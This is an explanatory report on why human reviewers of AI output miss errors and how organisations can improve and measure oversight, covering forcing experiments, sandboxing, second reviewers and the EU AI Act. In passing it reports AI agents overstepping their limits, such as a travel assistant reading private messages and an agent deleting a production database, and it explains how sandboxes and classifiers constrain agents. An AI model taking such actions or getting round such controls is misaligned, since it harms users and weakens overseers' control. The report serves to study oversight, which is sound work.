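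The experiment did not test why this happened. Someone who has told the assistant to ask before spending money may feel protected just by being asked. She may also consider only whether she minds the purchase and forget to check whether she requested it. Yan randomly assigned participants at first but later recruited more people only for the rule-writing group, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

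Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. All 31 rule-writers who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved it, as did 88% of the people who saw every prompt. The call went beyond the task, but many travellers would welcome it. Letting the assistant read private messages is harder to excuse. When prompted, 74% of the rule-writers allowed it, compared with 35% of the people who saw every prompt.

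### How false alerts crowd out true ones

Reviewers of alerts routinely dismiss them, so habit leads them to dismiss real problems too. Most of the alerts a fraud analyst, security analyst or content moderator sees can be false even when the system is accurate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. A model that flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and only 1% of the honest ones produces 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones.

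Now suppose the bank makes the model more sensitive to catch some of the 10 frauds it misses. The model then flags 95 of the frauds, but also 10% of the honest payments. The table applies the earlier stopping model to the analysts, using the same figures as before. A check finds real fraud at a rate of 0.5 per minute, a missed fraud costs $1,000 and a minute of work costs $1. In the last row, the bank doesn't hire anyone to handle the extra alerts.

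| Model setting | Correct alerts | False alerts | Time spent on each false alert | Total hours of checking | Correct alerts dismissed | Frauds stopped (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 999 | 7.6 min | 130 | 2 | 88 |
| Sensitive, with enough analysts | 95 | 9,990 | 3.1 min | 521 | 20 | 75 |
| Sensitive, with the same analysts | 95 | 9,990 | 46 sec | 130 | 65 | 30 |

The more sensitive model flags more fraud, but the bank stops less of it. In the second row, the analysts have enough time and are right to skip long checks, because each alert is too unlikely to be real to justify one. In the last row, they also run out of time. Neither row includes habituation, which would make the results worse.

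These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that all alerts look alike and that analysts know how many are real. If the model gives each alert a score, analysts can start with the most suspicious and lose much less.

Analysts discover a wrong dismissal sooner when the victim notices the harm and reports it. A customer whose money is missing will usually complain to the bank within weeks. But an intruder who has stolen a password has reason to stay hidden, so a security analyst who dismisses a correct alert may count it as another false alarm and trust the next alert a little less.

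## Which changes to the work help reviewers catch more?

An organisation that wants reviewers to catch more errors can change when they see the AI's answer, what they see beside it, how many items they review, or who else checks the work. Researchers have tried some of these changes on people reviewing AI output. Others come from radar watching, airport security and breast screening, so it is less certain how well they would work for AI output. Nearly all of them take extra time, and a change that fixes one cause of wrong approvals may not fix another.

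### Deciding first

*Deciding first* means recording one's own judgment before seeing the AI's. It should keep the AI's answer from shaping what the reviewer notices, and it gives her something to compare that answer with. Researchers call it a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means using steps that make people reason deliberately when they make a decision. Doctors have long used other forms, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

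*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known early test. 199 American online workers looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested an answer, but it missed the right ingredient for a quarter of the meals. In two designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. In three forcing designs, they either chose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

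| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With forcing, people answered correctly when the AI was wrong about three times as often as with immediate suggestions, though still far less often than people who never saw the AI's suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the figures, accuracy when the AI was right was about 72% with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing, so part of the effect was a general reluctance to follow the AI. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so the benefit may have come from any interruption rather than from deciding first. People tended to do worst on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted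 most.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Dong Yan (2026) isolated the effect of deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke up but took notes and finished her work, and the misleading advice treated her silence as a lack of engagement. With misleading recommendations, trainees who decided first chose the right plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. With good recommendations, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. That difference could easily be chance, but the experiment could not rule out that deciding first lowered accuracy by roughly 10 points when the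 recommendations were good.

In an earlier test, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in imaginary criminal cases (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*). Wrong advice from a supposed AI reduced people's accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it after.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no such protection. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Participants read in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier validation. Half saw the AI's verdict before hearing each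 recording. The others listened and answered first, and could change their answer after seeing the verdict.

The researchers made the AI less accurate as the session went on. It was correct on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. With the last ten, they also paired each sound with a graph of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

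Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where every AI verdict was wrong. There, people who decided before seeing the AI's verdict were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw it first. The people who decided first therefore accepted nearly half of the wrong verdicts. Their unaided answers had not become detectably less accurate during the session, so many of them must have recorded the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one. Afterwards, only six people (12.5%), three in each group, mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

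The 13-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about 7 points, so deciding first may have done no harm there, although a large benefit is unlikely. Everyone heard the blocks in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. Nobody can separate the effect of the AI's total failure from that of the mismatched graphs, and clinical tools would rarely fail this quickly. Participants knew each patient's age group and sex but had no vital signs or other clinical information, and more than a third had not yet qualified.

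The promise of 96% accuracy may be one reason people gave up correct answers. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is 96% accurate, it will be right in 86% of their disagreements, so she should usually give way. If its accuracy has dropped to 50%, she will be right in 80% of their disagreements. Deciding first exposes a disagreement, but the reviewer also needs a realistic idea of the AI's error rate to judge whether to give way.

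She could have got that idea from her disagreements with the AI. Under the same assumptions, she would expect to disagree with it on 2 or 3 of the first ten sounds, 4 or 5 of the second ten, 5 of the third and 8 of the last. People evidently don't keep this tally in their heads, but software could keep it across a whole department. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction. An organisation that records reviewers' first answers could also send disagreements to another person, instead of leaving the reviewer to resolve them alone and possibly abandon a correct answer.

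Two other results suggest that deciding first doesn't reliably help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 people, particularly those who disliked effortful thinking. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second. The difference was not significant, and both groups beat the 75% scored by clinicians without AI. When the AI is usually right, the order should have little effect on overall scores, so this trial is weaker evidence of how well people catch its mistakes.

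How much time deciding first adds depends on the output. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists did not take longer over X-rays when they had to make a provisional decision first. But deciding first on a forty-page report would mean writing the report. It might be more practical for reviewers to decide only the most important part first. A radiologist could note the main finding and the side of the body before opening the AI's draft. A programmer could write down cases that the code must handle, such as a charge followed by an equal refund, before reading the agent's version. None of these experiments tested deciding only part of the answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cautions that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

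### Warnings about AI error

A notice that the AI can be wrong is easy to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such notices in three experiments with students and online volunteers. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells predominated in a tissue sample. The AI misclassified every sample with one mix of colours, which came up in 10 of 60 trials. The table shows how often participants got those samples wrong while they had the AI's help.

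| Warning given at the start | Warned | Not warned | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% | – |
| A general notice that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% | – |
| The same general notice, in a repeat experiment | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, a further group learned that 80% of the recommendations were correct. They got 20% of these samples wrong, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. In the repeat experiment, the notice made no significant difference while the AI was on, and both groups made far more errors than people who worked alone.

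The notice may have offered some protection after the experimenters switched the AI off. People who had seen the notice then got 15% of the same kind of sample wrong, compared with 24% for people who had used the AI without the notice and 6% for people who had never had the AI. Only the group without the notice still did significantly worse than the people who had never had the AI.

Most participants already knew that the AI made errors, which is what the notice was meant to teach them. In the repeat experiment, more than 80% of those with AI help said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. A general warning makes people more cautious about every item, but it can't help them find the ones with errors.

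More specific warnings have had a similar problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with AI advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on the words the model was unsure of, and advice that hinted at an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in some settings, but people generally became no better at telling good advice from bad (their sensitivity, in signal detection terms). They seem instead to have become less willing to accept advice of either kind, which is a shift in their criterion.

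### Making a check cheaper

Reviewers will check more if each check takes less effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Their five studies had 731 participants. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem oneself.

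The stopping model shows why making defects easier to find could help more than urging reviewers to try harder. In the original example, a reviewer who finds defects at a rate of 0.5 per minute stops after 4.6 minutes and misses 10% of them. If a better display raises the rate to 2 per minute, she should stop after about 1.9 minutes, less than half the time, and miss only 2.5%.

One way to help reviewers catch more errors is to show the evidence beside each claim. A drafting tool could place each dose in a discharge letter next to the line of the patient's chart that it came from, so that the reviewer compares two numbers instead of searching the chart. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites research in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies were associated with less overreliance. *AI Watchdog*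 mentions another approach, which made a data analysis easier to check and correct by splitting it into steps and assumptions that users could edit.

Evidence beside a claim can also make an unchecked claim look checked. The physicians who found a supporting citation for a language model's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct answer. The display has to show information that would reveal a mistake, including evidence the AI didn't use. In the dose example, that might be the patient's kidney function, which is missing from the draft.

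Mitchell and colleagues propose that, before the reviewer starts, software check whatever doesn't require judgment, such as whether every cited article exists or whether the report and the scan order are for the same wrist. They also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting all its changes, because a person may be able to judge related edits more easily together than one at a time. Both proposals are untested. Developers would have to build and maintain the software checks, and reviewers might come to assume that a clean result covers more than it does.

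### Planted errors and feedback

Reviewers rarely learn what they missed. An organisation can change that by putting known defects, called *planted errors*, into the queue. Airports do this by projecting fictional threats onto X-rays of bags, then telling screeners whether they found them. This makes targets less rare and corrects screeners who have been stopping too soon. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

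Planting errors makes sense for reviewers who trust the AI too much, but it mostly wastes time for those who trust it about right. Suppose that 0.5% of documents are defective, and planted errors lead a reviewer who had the rate right to believe it is 2%. In the stopping model, she now spends 4.6 minutes on each document instead of 1.8. Over 1,000 documents, she catches one or two more real defects, which saves about $1,500, but the extra 47 hours of checking cost $2,800. If the rate had been 2% all along and she had believed it was 0.5%, she would catch about six more defects in the same 47 hours and save $6,000.

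Planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real mistakes. A reviewer who keeps finding misspelt names will learn that errors are easy to spot, and may stop checking before she reaches a plausible but wrong figure. Someone must remove every planted error before the item is released. The benefit may also fade, as it seemed to among the programmers after an obvious failure.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Acting on a single miss would be unwise, because a reviewer who catches 90% of defects will miss at least one of ten planted errors about 65% of the time. Planted errors can also measure how well people review, but reviewers may resent them as surveillance, especially if managers use the results to rate performance.

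### Breaks and rotation

Rest restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers, and even brief interruptions helped in another early experiment. The evidence from mammogram reading, which is closer to AI review, is less encouraging. Readers recalled more women after a break, but there was no sign that they had been missing more cancers before it. Breaks seem most likely to help when reviewers must catch a signal before it disappears, as when they watch an agent work live.

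A break can lead a reviewer to miss more defects if she still has to finish the same number of items. Suppose she takes 30 minutes off in a four-hour session, which leaves 12.5% less time for each item. In the stopping model, a check shrinks from 4.6 minutes to about 4.1, and the share of missed defects rises from 10% to 13%. The break has to improve her attention enough to make up for this, or her employer has to give her fewer items.

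Unlike rest, rotation might keep reviewers' skills from fading, which was Bainbridge's worry. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between versions of the same task with and without AI. A radiologist who writes some reports from scratch each week, for example, would keep practising the skills she needs to judge a draft. They also suggest sharing long or high-stakes jobs among several people. But a person who takes over an agent halfway through its work has to find out what it has already done.

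### Fewer, better-chosen requests

Reviewers have more time for each request if fewer arrive. One way to reduce requests from a coding agent is to run it in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where it can work freely because it can't reach anything outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in internal use.

The sandbox limits which files the agent can change and which servers it can contact. The operating system enforces these limits on the agent and on any program it starts. Both limits are necessary because an agent with open network access could send out the keys to a user's other systems, and an agent with unrestricted access to files could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. If the agent tries to exceed either limit, the user gets a prompt.

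Removing harmless requests also makes the remaining ones more worth reading. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and the sandbox removes 840 harmless ones, the dangerous share rises from 1% to about 6%. But Anthropic reported only the number of prompts, not whether users caught more of the dangerous ones. In the experiment with the imaginary travel assistant, people who saw 10 prompts approved overreaching actions at least as often as people who saw 18.

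Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone must configure each new capability. It also warns in its documentation that a sandboxed agent with any network access can still leak data it can read, and that one allowed to edit a project can still damage the project's code. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. They point out that each time a user clicks "always allow", the agent's permissions permanently expand, and that products have no systematic way of reducing them again. They blame an overly broad sandbox for the deletion of a production database in July 2025 by an agent from the software company Replit.

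Another option is to have a second AI screen the requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while the company's classifier blocked it 89% of the time. According to Hyrax, a software company, the classifier's performance did not decline as sessions went on. These results are a good reason not to rely on a tired person to catch plainly dangerous commands. They are weaker evidence about requests that are harmful only because they go against what the user wanted, such as sending an auditor the full invoices instead of the totals. A person is more likely to catch these, provided the request shows what is in the file.

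### A second reviewer

A second reviewer seems to offer a simple gain. If two people each miss 30% of defects and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But people tend to miss the same things. If each misses a share m and their misses have a correlation of ρ (rho), the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 30% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 19.5% of errors (9% + 10.5%). The second reviewer catches only about a third of what the first missed, instead of the 70% they would catch if their misses were independent.

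Some defects are harder for everyone to spot, so two reviewers' misses would be correlated even without an AI. Showing both reviewers the same AI verdict strengthens that correlation. Suppose a tool marks two-thirds of the defects, and each reviewer misses 10% of the marked ones and 70% of the others, or 30% overall. If the reviewers are otherwise independent, both will miss 1% of the marked defects and 49% of the unmarked ones, or 17% of all defects. The correlation between their misses is then about 0.4. Nearly all of the shared misses are defects that the tool also missed, which are the ones the organisation most needed a person to catch.

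| Arrangement | Defects that get through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% |
| Two reviewers with independent misses | 9% |
| Two reviewers who both see the tool's marks | 17% |
| Two reviewers, only one of whom sees the marks | 9% |
| Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 | 19.5% |
| The same two, if each relaxes and misses 45% | 33% |

The fourth row assumes that the reviewer without the tool misses 30% of defects whether or not the tool marked them. In practice, some defects would be hard for both the tool and the reviewer to catch, so the figure would be higher than 9%. Hiding the verdict from one of the two reviewers should still make them less likely to miss the same defects, and the only loss is the help that reviewer would have had from the tool.

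A reviewer who knows that a colleague will check the same item has less reason to be thorough. If both relax enough to miss 45% of defects, as in the last row, the pair lets through more defects than one careful person would. Not telling reviewers which items will get a second check might prevent this.

Two reviewers also cost twice as much as one and may reject more sound work. If each wrongly rejects 5% of sound items independently and either can stop an item, the pair will stop almost 10% of sound items. An organisation could limit both problems by using a second reviewer only for decisions that would be hard to undo.

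### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of wrong approvals | Change that might help | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's verdict sways the reviewer | Deciding first | AI review, with mixed results |
| The reviewer overestimates the AI | Stating its error rate | AI review, with weak and inconsistent effects |
| The reviewer overestimates the AI | Planted errors with feedback | Borrowed from visual search and airport screening |
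| Checking takes too much effort | Evidence beside the claim | AI review; it helps if the evidence can expose the error |
| Deadlines or quotas | More time per item, no volume targets | Mostly borrowed from patent examination |
| Long sessions of watching | Breaks and rotation | Borrowed from vigilance research |
| Habitual approval | Sandboxing and automatic screening | AI agents; fewer prompts and better blocking, but no proof that people read the rest more carefully |
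| One person's oversights | A second reviewer who can't see the AI's verdict | Double reading is borrowed from breast screening; hiding the verdict rests on the calculation above |
| Missing knowledge | A reviewer who knows the subject | AI review, from comparisons of experts and novices |

None of the other changes can make up for missing knowledge. The people who checked emissions figures would not have known the reporting rules even if they had decided first, taken a break and received a warning.

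It makes sense to cut the number of requests before asking reviewers to take more care with each one. Deciding first, fuller evidence and second reviews all add work, which would make matters worse for someone who already has hundreds of requests a day. Judging 200 agent requests a day with the full log would take more than two hours, but if sandboxing removed 84% of them, the remaining 32 would take about 21 minutes.

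## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are really checking?

An organisation that has cut its reviewers' requests from 200 a day to 32 still needs to know whether the reviewers read those 32. Some organisations in the European Union will soon have a legal reason to find out.

### What does the law ask?

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically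 or too much. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive that rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer" in the Act) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, if it controls them.

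These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment shortly before then postponed them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

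EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and adding a reviewer does not always avoid the restriction. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lender's decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on an automated score, even if an employee had the power to decide otherwise (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). A company could therefore meet its AI Act duties and still be making automated decisions.

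### Who has to deal with automation bias?

Article 14 mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the training and the working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes. In their view, any decision about what training and support Article 26 requires has to consider automation bias, which the same law mentions.

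They also worry that providers will do no more than tell reviewers that automation bias exists. They think this would fall short of Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective, and the weak and inconsistent results of warnings in experiments support their view. A provider might also make the system express so much doubt that reviewers reject good output. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about.

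Automation bias is hard to prove in an individual case, such as a rejected job applicant's complaint that a recruiter blindly followed the AI. Researchers detect the bias by comparing many decisions, and re-enacting a company's review process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Even a large average effect doesn't show whether the bias changed a particular decision. In the British mammogram experiment, readers missed about twice as many of the unmarked cancers with the AI as without it, but nobody could say which of those misses the AI had caused. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the reviewer's instructions and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

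The parties may disagree about what the right decision was. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, the provider of a hiring tool considers its selections fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair under the provider's rule, but an employer who has read the applications may disagree, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. A recruiter who approved the list was therefore wrong under the provider's rule but might be right in the employer's view or under EU law.

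### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. He argues that such policies can make matters worse, because officials adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that a person will make the final decision, and that person takes the blame when the tool fails.

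One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if judges aren't allowed to change any sentence because of a score, they have no reason to use it. If they are allowed to, he argues, the court should have asked whether the score was accurate and fair enough for that use, instead of relying on judges to correct it.

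Organisations can test oversight instead of assuming that it works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of doing so. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist, with items such as whether the reviewer has had training and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a reviewer could pass every item and still miss most errors. In the second, reviewers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they catch its errors. This measures actual performance, but it takes expertise and money, the results may not apply elsewhere, and nobody knows how often to repeat the test. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

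Green also wants government agencies to run laboratory studies of how people use an algorithm, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and to adopt it only if it improves participants' decisions. Agencies would then keep monitoring it in use. The disagreement is over what a good result would justify. Green thinks police should not use facial recognition even if officers catch all its errors, because accurate surveillance can also violate people's rights. Measuring a catch rate can help test his claim that reviewers don't work as a safeguard, but it can't settle whether police should use the technology.

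### What can the logs reveal?

The easiest measures to collect come from records that the software already keeps. An approval rate means little unless the organisation knows how often the AI is wrong, because a careful reviewer and one who clicks at random can have the same rate.

Counting **overrides** has the same problem. Some official guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding, which gives organisations a reason to encourage disagreement. But Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and that this inflated detention rates. A reviewer with an override target could also meet it by rejecting a few harmless items a day. It is more useful to check which overrides were right, and whether reviewers override more often for some groups of people than for others.

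**Time per item** can expose a check that never happened, such as a forty-page report approved in five seconds. Less extreme times are a poor guide to how carefully someone checked. Mammogram readers became much faster during a session without detectably missing more cancers, and a reviewer can leave a document open without reading it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes timing the whole process for AI agents, from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. A growing delay before review would suggest that the organisation has too few reviewers for the number of flags, even if each reviewer works carefully.

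The amount of **evidence opened** is closer to a measure of checking, but opening a little may not be enough. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, an AI model reviewed drafts containing planted errors and could look up lines in companies' financial statements. It caught about a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. If a log records only "source opened", it could describe either review. People can also open a source without reading it, and will probably do so if their manager counts clicks.

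A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether an item is sound, since most programmers who missed a silent defect were confident in the code. A fall in confidence might be more useful as a warning about the AI. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, physicians who answered first became less confident in those answers as the AI got worse, even though the answers were no less accurate. They seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. If confidence fell across a whole department after a software update, it would make sense to test the software before retraining the staff. However, this result was exploratory, and people may inflate their ratings if they think a low one will count against them.

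### Reviewing a sample again

An organisation can find errors its reviewers miss by having someone review a random sample again without seeing the first decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI, and requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement. However, a hurried reviewer could paste the same reason into every approval.

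Such audits need large samples when defects are rare. The imaginary reviewer at the start of this report released one defective item among 187 approvals. At that rate, more than half of random samples of 100 approvals would contain no defects. If the second reviewer catches everything and finds nothing wrong in 300 approvals, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are defective. But if the AI makes mistakes in only 1% of its output, that result is little evidence of careful checking.

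If the sample also includes rejected items, the organisation can estimate the first reviewer's catch rate. For example, if the second reviewer finds 20 defects and the first had already caught 15 of them, the estimate is 75%. This estimate will be too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same defects. In the earlier example, where each reviewer misses 30% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate would be 85% instead of the true 70%. The second reviewer therefore needs more time than the first, and preferably different tools or knowledge.

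### How many planted errors are enough?

An organisation that plants errors knows where they are, so it doesn't depend on a second person to find them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. This would include flaws that the monitors never pass to a person, which a test of the reviewers alone would leave out.

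The number of planted errors needed to estimate a catch rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For a catch rate near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62 planted errors. The table shows how long it would take to collect enough results if each reviewer gets two a day.

| What the organisation wants to know | Planted errors needed | One reviewer | Team of ten |
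|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate to within 10 points | 62 | 31 working days | 4 working days |
| Catch rate to within 5 points | 246 | 123 working days | 13 working days |
| Whether the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 70% | About 290 before and 290 after | 145 working days for each period | 15 working days for each period |

The last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The team's results are an average, so they could hide one person who catches almost nothing. After 31 days, an organisation can spot someone who approves everything, but it can't reliably rank two colleagues who scored 75% and 85%, so it should not base bonuses on such scores. A reviewer could also catch every planted error by rejecting everything, so the organisation needs to track false rejections too.

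The result depends heavily on which errors the organisation plants. Two recent tests of AI systems that review scientific papers illustrate this, though neither tested people. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the first set of 100 planted errors was so basic that the benchmark was useless for comparing models. Making better errors meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, such as removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. One system found 53% of the numerical errors but only 9% of the citation errors. A manager could therefore raise a team's catch rate by planting easier errors, and a serious weakness might not show in a single overall figure.

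An organisation could plant copies of real errors from its own records, but somebody noticed those errors, so they may be easier to spot than the ones nobody has found. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes the related point that planted errors measure how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure, because it makes defects seem more common. Suppose that 1 of the 200 items a reviewer sees each day is defective, and the organisation adds 2 planted errors. She now sees defects in about 1.5% of items instead of 0.5%. If she adjusts fully to the higher rate, the stopping model described earlier predicts that she will check each item for about 4.1 minutes instead of 1.8 and miss 13% of defects instead of 40%. The organisation would measure a catch rate of 87%, which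 is accurate while the planting continues. If the organisation stopped planting errors after a month, the catch rate could fall back to 60% without anyone noticing.

### What counts as success?

An organisation can't judge whether a reviewer is worth having from a catch rate alone, even an accurate one. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone.

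Their own results show how the tests can disagree. In the first block of heart sounds, physicians using the AI were less accurate than the AI itself, so they failed the first test. In the later blocks, when the AI was failing, they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided, so they passed the first test and failed the second. The first test is easy to pass when the AI is bad, and the second is easy when the reviewer is weak. A hospital deciding whether to let the AI work unsupervised needs the first test, and one deciding whether to introduce the AI at all needs the second.

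Overall accuracy is the wrong score for either test when defects are rare. The imaginary reviewer would fail the first test on accuracy, because releasing everything unread would score higher. But Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose a released defect costs $1,000 and a false rejection costs $20. Releasing everything, including the four defective items, would cost $4,000 a shift. With the reviewer, one missed defect and ten false rejections would cost $1,200, so she passes unless her time costs more than $2,800 a shift.

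The second test requires results from people working without the AI, which many organisations stop collecting once they adopt it. If reviewers decide before seeing the AI's output, their initial answers can provide these results. Otherwise, the organisation could withhold the AI's output for a random sample of items.

### Who should answer for a wrong approval?

Suppose the same reviewer has an eight-hour shift to check her 200 items, or 2.4 minutes each. In the stopping model, with 2% of items defective, she should spend 4.6 minutes on each, or more than 15 hours in all. Even if she takes no breaks and never loses concentration, she will miss about 30% of the defects, compared with 10% if she had enough time. About two-thirds of her wrong approvals would then come from the workload her employer set.

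*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, and enough self-control to act on it. This reviewer can reject any item, but she doesn't have time to work out which ones she should reject. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for defects she could not have found in 2.4 minutes, though she is responsible if she had the time and the evidence and chose not to look.

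Blame often falls on the person closest to the mistake. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds him and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use such a system. The detective should still have looked for other evidence before making an arrest, but disciplining him left in place a system that could produce more false matches.

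Mitchell and colleagues observe that the burden of overseeing AI agents currently falls almost entirely on users, and argue that developers and deployers should share it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability with physicians. A sensible way to divide accountability is by the cause of the mistake. If the cause was an impossible quota, the employer should answer for it, and if it was a permission prompt that hid what a command would do, the provider should. The AI Act is consistent with this, since Articles 14 and 26 place duties on providers and deployers, but it does not settle whether a physician who signs a wrong report is also liable under her profession's rules.

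A reviewer who can't keep up should say so, but many review screens offer only "approve" and "reject". A third button, marked "not checked", would let her release an urgent item without vouching for it, or pass it to someone with more time. The organisation would then have a daily count of the items nobody had reviewed, so managers could not later claim they hadn't known about them.
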